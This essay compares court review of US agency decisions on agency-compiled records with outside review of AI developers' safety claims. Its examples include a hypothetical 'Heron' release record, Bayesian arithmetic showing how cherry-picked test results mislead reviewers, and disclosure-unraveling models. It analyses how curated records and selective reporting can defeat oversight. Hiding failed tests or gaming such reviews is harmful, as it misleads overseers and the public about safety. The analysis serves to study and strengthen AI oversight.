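# External review of AI developers on a record the developer selects, compared with court review of agencies

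## Court review of agencies and outside review of AI developers

When a United States federal agency denies a visa, grants a license or issues a regulation, the people affected can usually ask a federal court to review the decision. The court normally reviews it without a trial, by reading the material the agency had in front of it when it decided. The agency itself compiles and files this material, which lawyers call the administrative record. The rule that limits the court to that record is called the record rule.

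Outside reviewers often assess the safety claims of advanced AI developers much as courts review agencies. They read documents that the developer wrote, largely about tests that the developer ran, and judge whether the conclusions follow. In both settings the reviewer works from a curated record, a set of documents that the party under review chose. The largest difference is that the law requires an agency to give reasons for its decisions and defend them in court if an affected person sues, while AI developers have mostly accepted outside review voluntarily, on terms they helped to set.

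### What the law asks of an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), passed by Congress in 1946 and now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, gives courts power to review "agency action." The term covers rules, orders, licenses, sanctions, refusals of any of these, and failure to act. Most agency action is either rulemaking, in which an agency sets a general standard, or adjudication, in which it decides a particular matter such as one person's application. Gavoor and Platt's *Administrative Records and the Courts* reports 3,281 final rules for 2017 and a backlog of 1.1 million cases at the Social Security Administration alone. With some exceptions, courts review only final action, so a challenge to a preliminary ruling has to wait until the agency has finished.

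Agencies must explain their decisions, though often only briefly. The U.S. Code requires an agency that adopts a rule after inviting public comment to include a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. An agency that denies an application must ordinarily notify the applicant promptly and give its grounds.

When someone sues over an agency's action, the Administrative Procedure Act requires the court to set it aside if the court finds the action "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law." In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or offers an explanation that runs against the evidence it had. The judge decides whether the agency's reasons hold up against its evidence,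 not whether he or she would have made the same choice, so the outcome depends a good deal on which evidence the judge sees. The Act tells the court to review "the whole record" or the parts of it that the two sides cite. Congress did not define "the whole record," and litigants still dispute what belongs in it.

### *Camp v. Pitts* and the record already in existence

The case that set the modern form of the rule began in 1967, when a group of applicants asked the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal official who charters national banks, for permission to open a bank in Hartsville, South Carolina. The Comptroller gathered information from a bank examiner and interested parties, then refused in a short letter. The applicants asked him to reconsider. After a second field examination he refused again, this time writing that he could not reach a favorable conclusion on the need for a new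 bank. He listed five institutions that already served the area, each with deposits between $5.4 million and $12.8 million.

The applicants sued. The trial court read the entire administrative record along with the two letters and ruled for the Comptroller. The court of appeals thought the letters were too unclear to review and ordered a trial. At that trial, the applicants would open with proof of their case and any other relevant evidence, the Comptroller could call witnesses against the new bank, and the trial judge would make his own findings.

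The U.S. Supreme Court threw out that order in *Camp v. Pitts* (1973). The stricter "substantial evidence" test, which applies to decisions made on a hearing record, did not apply because neither the banking statute nor the APA required the Comptroller to hold a hearing. A fresh trial would have been proper if the agency's fact-finding procedures had been inadequate, or in certain suits to enforce an agency's action, but the only complaint here was that the Comptroller had not explained his decision adequately. The arbitrary-and-capricious test therefore applied, and a court using it should look to "the administrative record already in existence, not some new record made initially" in court. If the explanation was too limited to review, the judge could obtain affidavits or testimony from the agency about its reasons.

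The justices then set a limit on agencies. The Comptroller had given a curt reason at the time, that the area did not need another bank, and the reviewing court had to judge his decision on that finding. If the record did not support the finding, the court was to vacate the decision and remand it, or send it back to the agency to reconsider.

Courts keep to the agency's record because Congress gave the decision to the agency. A judge who hears new witnesses and makes new findings about a bank charter has in effect taken that decision over from the Comptroller. A federal appeals court gave much the same reason in a 2009 contract dispute that Gavoor and Platt recount, when it reversed a trial judge who had let both sides add whatever they liked to the record. The appeals court warned that new evidence can turn a limited review into a new decision.

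But the rule also makes the reviewer depend on the record. In *Camp* the justices assumed that the trial court had the entire record, so the case offers little guidance when one side suspects the agency withheld something.

### One case from petition to ruling

Most record review concerns matters that never make the news. John Koeltl, a federal trial judge in New York, dealt with one such matter in *Han v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2025).

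Xueyan Han, a Chinese citizen who worked in finance, petitioned in December 2020 for a visa that the United States reserves for people of "extraordinary ability." An applicant without a major international award must satisfy at least three of ten criteria and then persuade the agency that he stands near the top of his field. Han offered evidence on eight. In August 2023 the immigration agency, USCIS, told him his evidence fell short and asked for more. He replied with a letter and further documents, now relying on six criteria. On December 26, 2023, the agency denied the petition, finding that he met none of the six. For three of them, it wrote that his reply had not addressed the criterion.

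Han sued in February 2024. The agency then filed its certified administrative record, which had at least 987 pages and included his petition, the agency's request, his reply and the denial. Both sides asked for judgment without a trial, which is usual because whether a record supports a decision counts as a question of law.

The denial, which took up the first eight pages of the record, said Han had ignored three criteria. His answers on those criteria were at pages 645 to 651. Koeltl compared the two and found the agency's statements inaccurate. The government conceded that USCIS had overlooked material about one of Han's companies, but argued that the mistake was harmless because the criterion required leading roles in at least two organizations and his evidence on the others was weak. Koeltl rejected this argument because the agency had not relied on that weakness when it denied the petition.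 In June 2025, four and a half years after the petition was filed, he sent it back to the agency without taking a position on whether Han deserved the visa.

Record review worked here even though the agency, which lost, had compiled the record. It helped that Han knew what he had sent, so he would have noticed at once if the agency had left his reply out. But neither he nor any other applicant could notice that a memo from one official to another was missing.

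Between the filing of a lawsuit and the ruling, the agency compiles and certifies the record. Few agencies assemble a record as they go, according to Gavoor and Platt, and often they search their systems for the relevant documents only after someone has sued. Records have ranged from 761 pages to more than a million. The agency then certifies to the court that the record is complete, but no standard wording exists. *Kiakombua v. McAleenan* (2019), a ruling of the federal trial court in Washington (D.D.C.), mentions an accepted certificate of a single sentence, in which the official certified the attached papers as "a true copy of the administrative record." The judge in that case had ordered a fuller certificate. As the D.D.C.'s *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel* records, she wanted a statement from personal knowledge that the copy was complete and covered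 everything the decision-makers had considered, "directly or indirectly." Although an agency may not skew the record by excluding unfavorable information, a principle that the court repeated in *Forest County Potawatomi Community v. United States of America*, the agency's own employees decide what the record includes.

### What AI developers write

Outside review of AI relies mostly on four kinds of document, which differ in length, purpose, and how openly they argue for a conclusion.

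A model card is a short standard summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. The developer writes it, usually when releasing the model, for people deciding whether to use the model or build on it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by researchers mostly at Google, proposed the format and recommended that developers report results separately for different groups of people and conditions of use.

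A developer usually publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what the model can do, which safety tests the company ran and which safeguards it put around the model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023. Customers, researchers and governments read system cards, which makes the cards the closest thing the industry has to a common public account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the cards often refer to outside evaluators but frequently leave out details of method, and that developers sometimes do not name the evaluators.

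A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer prepares it before a major decision such as a release, and an independent reviewer examines it before it goes to the decision-maker, who might be a board of directors or a regulator. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transportation. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics in those industries argued that a company could follow every design rule without ever thinking through whether its plant was safe. The starting assumption in a safety case is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year.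 The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities such an event would require, and the evidence includes test reports and the findings of outside testers. The paper also reports an old criticism that safety cases can give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write and review.

A risk report, the newest of these forms, is a developer's periodic account of the risks its models pose and why it judges them acceptable. It can cover a company's models together, and its readers include the public and outside reviewers who comment on the reasoning. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote an early risk report about sabotage, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first true audits of an AI developer, though at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

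None of these documents is quite an administrative record. Han's file contained his own letters, so the judge could compare them with the agency's account of them. A system card contains the developer's account, while most of the test logs, transcripts and internal memos behind it stay in the company. Its closest counterpart in *Camp* is the Comptroller's letter about the need for a bank, but the trial court there also had the file.

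### Reading, testing and working inside

How much of that underlying file an external reviewer sees depends on the kind of review. In the simplest kind, the reviewer only reads documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes reviewers who check whether a test measures what the developer says it measures and whether the developer's conclusions follow from the results. A biologist might ask whether a set of questions about pathogens tests the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review can expose bad arguments, but not a well-designed test that the developer ran incorrectly. The Forum also accepts that documents describe how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. It lists the selective use of supportive data among the faults that reviewers look for, but reviewers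 can catch this only if they also receive the unsupportive data.

Other reviewers test the model themselves. They may repeat the developer's own tests, use their own methods, or try to break through the safeguards as an attacker would. Repeating tests has uncovered coding errors and models whose answers change with small changes in wording. But repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, which the Frontier Model Forum says are often difficult to obtain. British and American government institutes have found problems before release that developers then fixed. However, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. Testers produce evidence that the developer did not write, so their review does not depend entirely on the record the developer selects, but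 the developer still decides which model they get and for how long.

A few reviewers do embedded assessments, working inside the company with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. Brundage and colleagues want audits to move in this direction, with auditors examining training processes and governance records and interviewing staff. At the top of their scale, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but they do not think anyone can yet carry out such an audit.

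So far, developers have largely made the choice among these. Reviewers work under individually negotiated contracts, usually confidential, and depend on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Developers can also influence when a review happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Legislators have begun to act through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues judge that the two state laws only partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Han could take his agency to court without its consent, and the court could expect to receive the file, whereas an outsider who doubts a system card can usually only ask the developer for more information.

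A reviewer who finds every conclusion in a system card well supported has learned that the developer's reasoning fits the evidence the developer presented. Because the developer chose that evidence, the reviewer may not be able to conclude much more.

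## What counts as the record

Showing that an agency or a developer left something out of the record requires first settling what belonged in it. Courts agree that an agency's record consists of the materials before it when it made its decision, but they differ over whether that includes a paper only junior staff read, a study the agency read and rejected, or a memo in which one official advised another.

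### Considered, seen or relied on

Judges often take their test for what counts as the record from a dispute between Blaine Thompson, a security shift captain at the Palo Verde nuclear power plant in Arizona, and the plant's operator. Thompson complained to federal regulators that the operator had failed to investigate an alleged rape by one of its guards. He later filed complaints with the Department of Labor, alleging that the operator had retaliated by changing his job. He and the operator settled in 1987. The operator wanted a dismissal "with prejudice," which might block later lawsuits over the same events, and Thompson wanted one without prejudice. Their lawyers compromised by leaving the point out of the agreement, but the Secretary of Labor approved the settlement and dismissed the complaints with prejudice.

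The lawyers' letters showed that they had left the point out on purpose, but the department argued that the letters were not part of the record. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed in *Thompson v. United States Department of Labor* (1989). It wrote that the whole record covers everything the agency's decision-makers "directly or indirectly considered," including evidence against the agency's position, so the file the agency submits may be incomplete. The lawyers had sent the letters to the department's administrative law judge, who approved the settlement before it went to the Secretary, and the court found that he had at least indirectly considered the negotiations.

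The same opinion contains a narrower test. Because the court was reviewing the Secretary's decision and not the administrative law judge's, it said the "critical inquiry" was whether the letters were before the Secretary at the time. The official file sent to the Secretary omitted them, but they became part of the record because Thompson supplied them when he asked the Secretary to reconsider.

Without that request, the two tests would have given different results. Senior officials mostly read summaries, so a test based on what the decision-maker personally saw lets staff shape the record by choosing what to include in them. The phrase "directly or indirectly considered" also covers the material behind the summary.

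Some judges have used even wider wording. A 1993 Ninth Circuit ruling defined the whole record as "everything that was before the agency pertaining to the merits of its decision." Read literally, that could include any relevant document the agency held, whether or not anyone had looked at it. Judge Marsha Berzon collected this and other earlier rulings by the court in a statement attached to *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries* (2024), a case about logging in Oregon.

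Under the narrowest test, the record would include only what the agency relied on, so the agency would leave out any evidence it had found unpersuasive. Under the 1993 ruling, a complete record must include at least everything the agency relied on. In 2017 the federal government argued in the Supreme Court that judges should review its decisions only on the documents it had selected. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four justices at an early stage of the case, answered that to review a decision, judges need to see the material against it as well as the material for it. According to Berzon, the full Court later declined to adopt the government's position.

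### The file, the docket and the court record

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, tried to define "considered" in its Recommendation 2013-4. An agency has considered a document if someone with substantive responsibility for the decision reviewed it and gave its contents at least some attention. The record does not have to include every paper staff came across while searching a drawer. It should generally include a document that someone read to judge whether it mattered, unless the document turned out to be unrelated to the subject. Staff should not leave a document out because the reader disagreed with its analysis or because the agency did not rely on it.

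The recommendation covers only rules that agencies adopt after inviting public comment. It distinguishes three bodies of material that lawyers often confuse. The rulemaking record consists of notices, public comments, transcripts of any oral presentations, advisory committee reports, and anything else the agency considered or the law required it to consider. The public docket is the version the agency shows to the public, online or in a reading room. The administrative record for judicial review is what the agency files in court, with an index and an official's affidavit attesting to the contents. An agency can withhold privileged or legally protected material from both the docket and the court filing.

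The agency makes the docket and the court filing by removing material from the rulemaking record, so a critic can at least ask what it removed and why. ACUS found that some agencies list the privileged documents they withhold, others do not mention them, and many decide case by case. It urged agencies to publish a written policy.

Currey's *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims* starts a step earlier, with all the documents from which an agency builds its internal file on a decision. Staff narrow these to the internal file and then narrow the file to the court record. At each step, Currey writes, they "select, prune, and discard," and the record becomes a less accurate picture of how the agency decided.

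An AI developer's material can have similar layers: internal test logs and messages, perhaps a confidential packet for an outside reviewer, and a published card. But developers have no common definition of the full set of material. An outsider who compares the card with the packet can see that they differ but not what the developer left out of both.

### Why internal deliberations stay out

Agencies usually omit internal deliberations (the advice, recommendations and debate that come before a decision) from the record, even when the decision-maker read them closely. A legal privilege protects these papers, on the theory that officials will advise less frankly if they expect an opponent to read their words in court.

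In *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross* (2019), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave agencies' internal documents more protection than the privilege does. Oceana, a conservation group, had challenged the government's method for estimating the number of fish that crews catch and throw back off the northeastern coast. The law required the National Marine Fisheries Service to use the best scientific information available, so Oceana argued it was entitled to internal documents about the science. It also objected that the Service had not listed all the deliberative documents it was withholding.

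The court rejected both arguments. A judge on ordinary review assesses the reasons the agency gave, so officials' earlier discussions are immaterial unless someone shows bad faith or improper behavior. A party has to list a privileged document only if the other side could otherwise have demanded it, and nobody can demand immaterial documents. The agency therefore did not have to list or produce its deliberations. Instead of a list, the court accepted the agency's certification that the record was complete, treating this as a formal assurance that the agency had evaluated its internal papers before excluding them.

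The Ninth Circuit adopted the same rule in *Blue Mountains*. The Forest Service wanted to remove diseased trees around Walton Lake, a recreation site in Oregon. It approved the project in 2015 and again in 2017, withdrew both approvals, and approved it a third time in 2020. An environmental group asked for the Service's deliberative papers, or a list of them, and for more than two thousand pages the Service had included in the record of an earlier lawsuit. The court refused. It accepted that the Service had restarted its analysis in 2019, with a new report on forest health, so the older papers were not automatically part of the record for the new decision. In April 2024 the judges amended their opinion to add that the privilege does not cover facts on which the agency relied, and that a court may check whether a document really is deliberative.

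Berzon and three colleagues objected that the ruling allowed agencies to "sanitize the record." She wrote that the Supreme Court cases behind the rule discourage judges from questioning officials afterward about their thinking, and do not concern documents that already existed when the agency decided. She added that a challenger who wants a list must point to a document that the agency wrongly excluded, but will rarely know that the document exists without the list.

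Her example was a Nevada case from 2022, *Bartell Ranch v. McCullough*. The Bureau of Land Management had assumed that any document its staff had not put in the case file was deliberative, so it excluded between six and eight thousand emails without checking each one. The mistake did not require bad faith, and it came to light only because the judge ordered a list. Berzon added that a member of the public who requests the same emails under the Freedom of Information Act and sues over a refusal is entitled to a list, with a reason for each document withheld.

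The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*, so the rule stands in both circuits. Currey reports that two other appeals courts, the Second and Fourth Circuits, have sometimes treated deliberative papers as part of the record, though the agency may then withhold them as privileged. A growing number of trial judges do the same, and the federal trial court in Wyoming requires a list with every administrative record.

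The D.C. Circuit's reasoning works best when advice and facts are in separate documents, but often they are not. An engineer who objects to a test will usually explain what went wrong with it, and that explanation may be the only written record of the problem. Currey notes that an agency acting in bad faith could label a document full of damaging facts "deliberative," and that a challenger would have little chance of proving that it had done so.

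### What the AI documents are for

AI developers have not agreed on a comparable test for what their documents must contain. The table compares the three main types of document with the administrative record.

| Document | Decision it supports | Who compiles it | When it closes | Must adverse evidence go in? | Does anyone certify it complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative record | The agency action under challenge | The agency | When the agency decides | Yes, if the agency considered it, apart from privileged material | Yes, an agency official |
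| Model card | A customer's choice to use the model or build on it | The developer | Usually at release, though the developer can revise it | No common rule, though the format has a place for limits | No |
| System card | The developer's release of the model | The developer | Usually at release, sometimes with later additions | No common rule | Not as a matter of course |
| Safety case | A release or another major step | The developer | Before the decision, with revisions as the system changes | A convincing argument has to answer it, but no common list sets out what to include | An independent reviewer may examine it, but no standard certificate exists |

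An administrative record covers one decision made by one agency on one date, so a judge can work out what was "before the agency." If a system card does not name who approved the release and when, readers cannot work out what that person had seen. A model card is even less like an administrative record because it is meant to inform the customer's decision, not the developer's. It could be honest and useful but contain almost nothing about why the developer thought the release was safe.

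Safety cases come closest to a legal record because each one is written to justify a particular conclusion. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them, and defines evidence as material that establishes trustworthy facts and leads directly to a claim. A developer who followed that definition strictly would have no obvious place for a failed test, which counts against the claim. In practice, this could bring a safety case close to the "relied on" test, although a good reviewer would expect the argument to address failures.

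Lee and colleagues also propose a "validator" that government bodies or accredited outsiders would use to check a safety case for completeness, consistency and authentic evidence. This check could catch an unsupported claim, but it could not reveal a test that the developer ran and never mentioned.

The record's closing date is also a problem. Lee and colleagues want developers to keep safety cases up to date, partly because a supplier may change a model without telling the companies that build on it. Updating makes sense for safety, but a reviewer assessing a past release needs the safety case as it stood on the release date, and a later version may have replaced it.

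### Twelve items before a release

The choice of test matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that a developer wants to release a model called Heron. A release committee must decide whether Heron is too weak at hacking to give attackers serious help. Under company policy, Heron may succeed in no more than two of twenty attempts to break into a simulated network.

On the day of the vote, the company holds twelve items. The safety team has studied the first nine. The committee's packet contains items 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and in its written decision the committee relies on all of these except item 7, an engineer's objection. In the table, "relied on" means that the committee based its decision on the item, "seen" means that the item reached the committee, and "considered" means that the committee or the safety team took it into account. An asterisk marks material that a court would probably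 call deliberative.

| Item | Documents that would normally carry it | Tests that would require it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set of questions about hacking, passed | Model card, system card, safety case | Relied on, seen, considered |
| 2. Test of whether Heron refuses harmful requests, passed | Model card, system card, safety case | Relied on, seen, considered |
| 3. Simulated break-in, failed with 4 successes in 20 | Perhaps the system card or safety case | Considered |
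| 4. Repeat of the break-in with new safeguards, passed with 1 success in 20 | System card, safety case | Relied on, seen, considered |
| 5. Week-long attack exercise, abandoned on the second day because of cost | None | Considered |
| 6. Outside testers' report, which found low risk but noted only five days of access | System card (in summary), safety case | Relied on, seen, considered |
| 7. Engineer's memo objecting to the repeat test* | None | Seen, considered |
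| 8. Draft system card with staff comments* | None | Considered |
| 9. Safety team's memo recommending release* | None | Relied on, seen, considered |
| 10. Results from a version of Heron three months older | None | None, unless the team used them for this decision |
| 11. Published study that an employee saved but never opened | None | None |
| 12. Trial customer's report of a suspicious answer, unread in the support inbox | None | None |

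The middle column is a guess at ordinary practice, and a candid developer could publish more. Of the legal tests, "relied on" requires five items, "seen" six and "considered" nine. Once deliberative papers are excluded, the first two tests require the same four items (1, 2, 4 and 6), all of which favor release. Only the "considered" test still requires the failed break-in and the abandoned exercise.

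The narrower tests would leave the failed break-in out of the record, and the omission would be easy to miss. Suppose the committee learned of it from one line in the safety team's memo, which said that an earlier setup had exceeded the limit. The memo is deliberative, so it is left out of the record, including that line. Under the "considered" test, the result itself stays in because the safety team worked from it when writing the memo.

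The engineer's memo is harder to classify. It gives her opinion that the repeat test was too easy, but also the fact that the repeat used a network of 12 machines where the original had 30. The amended *Blue Mountains* opinion denies the privilege to facts the agency relied on, but the committee ignored this one. An older ruling that Berzon quotes would leave any purely factual material unprotected. The record might still reveal the number of machines if it includes the full logs of the two tests, but not if it includes only the scores.

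Item 10 resembles the older papers in the Walton Lake case. A developer that retrains a model and tests it again can say, often fairly, that the earlier results describe a different system. A reviewer might still want the earlier results, because if a model suddenly does worse at hacking after three more months of training, the drop needs explaining.

The customer's report would enter the record only under the widest wording, which covers everything that was before the agency. ACUS would leave it out because nobody responsible for the decision read it. That seems reasonable as a rule about records, but it lets a company keep a warning out of its record by not reading it. Courts partly address this by forbidding an agency to ignore an important part of the problem, but that helps only if someone knows the warning existed.

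### What published AI documents leave out

Outsiders cannot compare a real developer's files with its publications in this way, but they can count what the publications omit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual survey, scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Developers disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. Stanford (2025), whose researchers run the survey, reports that IBM scored highest and that the 13 companies fell into three groups, with scores of about 75, 35 and 15.

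Part of the drop may come from changes to the survey. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* acknowledges that the team revised its criteria in 2025 for the first time. The team also added companies it had not scored before, such as DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies cannot explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might explain some of that fall.

The scores also depend partly on what companies chose to submit. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The survey team prepared the other six reports, including those on Anthropic and DeepSeek. The models the survey covered, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, are no longer their developers' newest.

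The widest gap was between types of business. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that, on questions about how companies build their models, the four that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. This may be because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

A company could score high on the survey without publishing its failures. The survey measures disclosure across many topics, and its team had no access to the companies' internal files, so the team could not count failed or abandoned tests that nobody mentioned. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues could see that system cards often omit details of method, but readers may be unable to tell when a card omits a whole test.

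It can be hard to say what counts as adverse evidence, as developers' safety frameworks show. Many developers publish these policies on how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, most of which were adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

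The scores are low, but the standard is demanding, and the paper allows that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scores also reflect what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But some of the gaps directly affect the record. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. In the Heron example, four break-ins in twenty counted as a failure only because the company had set a limit of two. If its policy had ruled out only "severe" capabilities, the company could have presented the same result in the system card as reassuring.

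Most of the companies also avoided committing to major steps such as pausing development, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate." Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might check whether a document matched the files it was based on. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

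They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments from one version of a framework to the next without clearly explaining why. Without a log of the changes, a reviewer reading about a test may not know which limit applied when the developer ran it, and so cannot tell whether the model passed.

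## How selection changes what evidence shows

A reviewer could check every item in the narrower version of Heron's record, find no errors, and still misjudge the model because the company left out the failed break-in. How badly the reviewer misjudges the model depends on how the company chose the items.

### Five passes, but from how many tests?

Suppose a model is either safe or unsafe, and a reviewer who has seen no test results thinks the two are equally likely. A safe model passes any given test with probability 0.9, and an unsafe one with probability 0.5. For either kind of model, the tests are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the probability of passing another.

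The developer runs five tests and reports that the model passed all five. A safe model is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each test, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. The tests are independent, so the ratios for the five passes multiply to 1.8⁵, or about 18.9. The odds started even, so they are now about 18.9 to 1 in favor of safety, or about a 95% chance that the model is safe.

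Now suppose the developer ran twenty tests and reported only five that passed. An unsafe model passes about ten of the twenty, so it has a 99.4% chance of passing at least five, compared with almost 100% for a safe model. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.006. A reviewer who knew how the developer had selected the results would put the chance of safety barely above the 50% they assumed before the report.

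The full log might contain 12 passes and 8 failures. The five passes that looked reassuring are among the 12, and they are genuine. A safe model is only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely as an unsafe one to fail a test, so the ratio for the whole log is 1.8¹² × 0.2⁸, or about 0.003. The chance that the model is safe falls to about 0.3%.

Leaving results out does this kind of damage when the developer chooses which results to report after seeing them. If the developer had instead drawn five of the twenty tests by lot and the model had passed all five, the reviewer could go back to 95%, even with fifteen results missing. The table shows how quickly the damage grows, assuming that the developer reports exactly five passes whenever it has at least five.

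| Tests the developer ran | Chance that a safe model gets at least five passes | Chance that an unsafe model does | Chance of safety, given a report of five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3% | 95% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% | 89% |
| 8 | 99% | 36% | 73% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 62% | 62% |
| 15 | Over 99.9% | 94% | 52% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

Five extra tests are enough to remove most of the report's value. With real tests, nobody knows the true pass rates of safe and unsafe models, and the tests often overlap. A reviewer may learn little more from five sets of similar questions about hacking than from one, so even an honest report of five passes could warrant less than 95%. Overlap also gives the developer less to choose from, since a model that fails one such test will probably fail the others.

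### Why silence can count as bad news

A reader who knows that the writer is choosing what to report can draw conclusions from what is missing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, the seller will disclose even unfavorable information. They assumed that the seller cannot lie and that buyers know the seller has the information.

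Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxed apples who may not lie but may say as little as he likes. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

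The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose each developer's model has a safety score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each developer knows its own score and can prove it. If all of them stay silent, a reviewer will assume the average, 0.5, so every developer above 0.5 gains by disclosing. Once those developers have disclosed, the silent ones average 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 discloses too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst developer has any reason to stay silent.

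Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer suspects that anything missing is unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything. If AI developers and their reviewers behaved this way, letting developers select the record would do little harm. Reviewers would treat every missing test as a failure, so developers would publish all their results.

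Milgrom stated that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." He suggested studying the case where the number of facts the salesman knows varies and the buyer cannot check it, but he did not do so himself. AI reviewers are usually in that buyer's position. A developer can prove that a model passed a test by handing over the logs, but it has no comparable way to prove that it ran no other tests. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can likewise prove each result but not that the set is complete.

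### When the developer may have nothing to show

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that unraveling stops partway if the silent party might have no evidence. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present the model in terms of a company and its investors, but it applies equally well to a developer and a reviewer.

Quality still ranges from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Some developers have evidence that reveals their quality. The others have none and cannot prove it, so the reviewer cannot tell them apart from developers hiding a bad result. Developers with evidence disclose it if that earns a better rating than silence, so those above a cut-off, T, disclose and those below it stay silent. A developer exactly at the cut-off gets the same rating either way, so T must equal the average quality of everyone who is silent.

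Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has evidence. The silent group includes the half of all developers who have none, with an average quality of 0.5. It also includes developers who have evidence but fall below T. They make up 0.5T of all developers, and their average quality is T/2. The average for the whole silent group gives the equation

T = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5T × T/2) / (0.5 + 0.5T)

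which simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers with evidence of quality below 0.41 say nothing, and the reviewer rates every silent developer at 0.41.

If the chance of having evidence rises to 90%, the equation becomes

T = (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9T × T/2) / (0.1 + 0.9T)

or 9T² + 2T − 1 = 0, and the cut-off falls to about 0.24. Silence now looks more suspicious, so developers with middling results come forward.

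But the share of all developers who hide a bad result barely changes, from 21% in the first case to 22% in the second, because more developers now have a result to hide. Hiding becomes rare only when evidence is nearly certain to exist. When the chance is 99%, the cut-off is 0.09 and 9% of developers hide a result. Developers who have no evidence are rated too low because others hide theirs. Their models average 0.5, but the reviewer rates them at 0.41 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

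Unraveling can also stop because disclosure has a cost. In a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, which Smith's slides also cover, everyone knows that the evidence exists, but publishing it costs c. The developer at the cut-off T now gets the same from disclosing, T − c, as from staying silent, T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 on the quality scale would keep everyone below 0.2 silent.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

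Dye's model fits AI in one important respect, since a developer cannot prove that it has no further evidence. Several of the model's other assumptions are doubtful.

To interpret a developer's silence, a reviewer has to know how likely it is that the developer has evidence. On a broad question, such as whether an AI model can help hackers, a large developer almost certainly has evidence, so the theoretical model implies that silence should be rare and damning. But reviewers mostly need to know about particular tests. For example, an outsider would have no way to estimate the chance that Heron's developer had abandoned an attack exercise.

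In the model, evidence is also a single number that the developer either shows or hides. A system card reports dozens of results, so readers can't easily tell when one is missing. A second model in Milgrom's paper is closer to this situation. The salesman has more facts than the buyer can take in, and he reports the most favorable ones. Both of them expect this, and the salesman doesn't need to lie or refuse to answer.

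Both Grossman and Dye assume that disclosures are true. Grossman justified this by supposing that the buyer could easily check them after the sale, for example by weighing a diamond. Outsiders can rarely check an AI test so easily. Publishing the details of a test for dangerous abilities might also help attackers or competitors.

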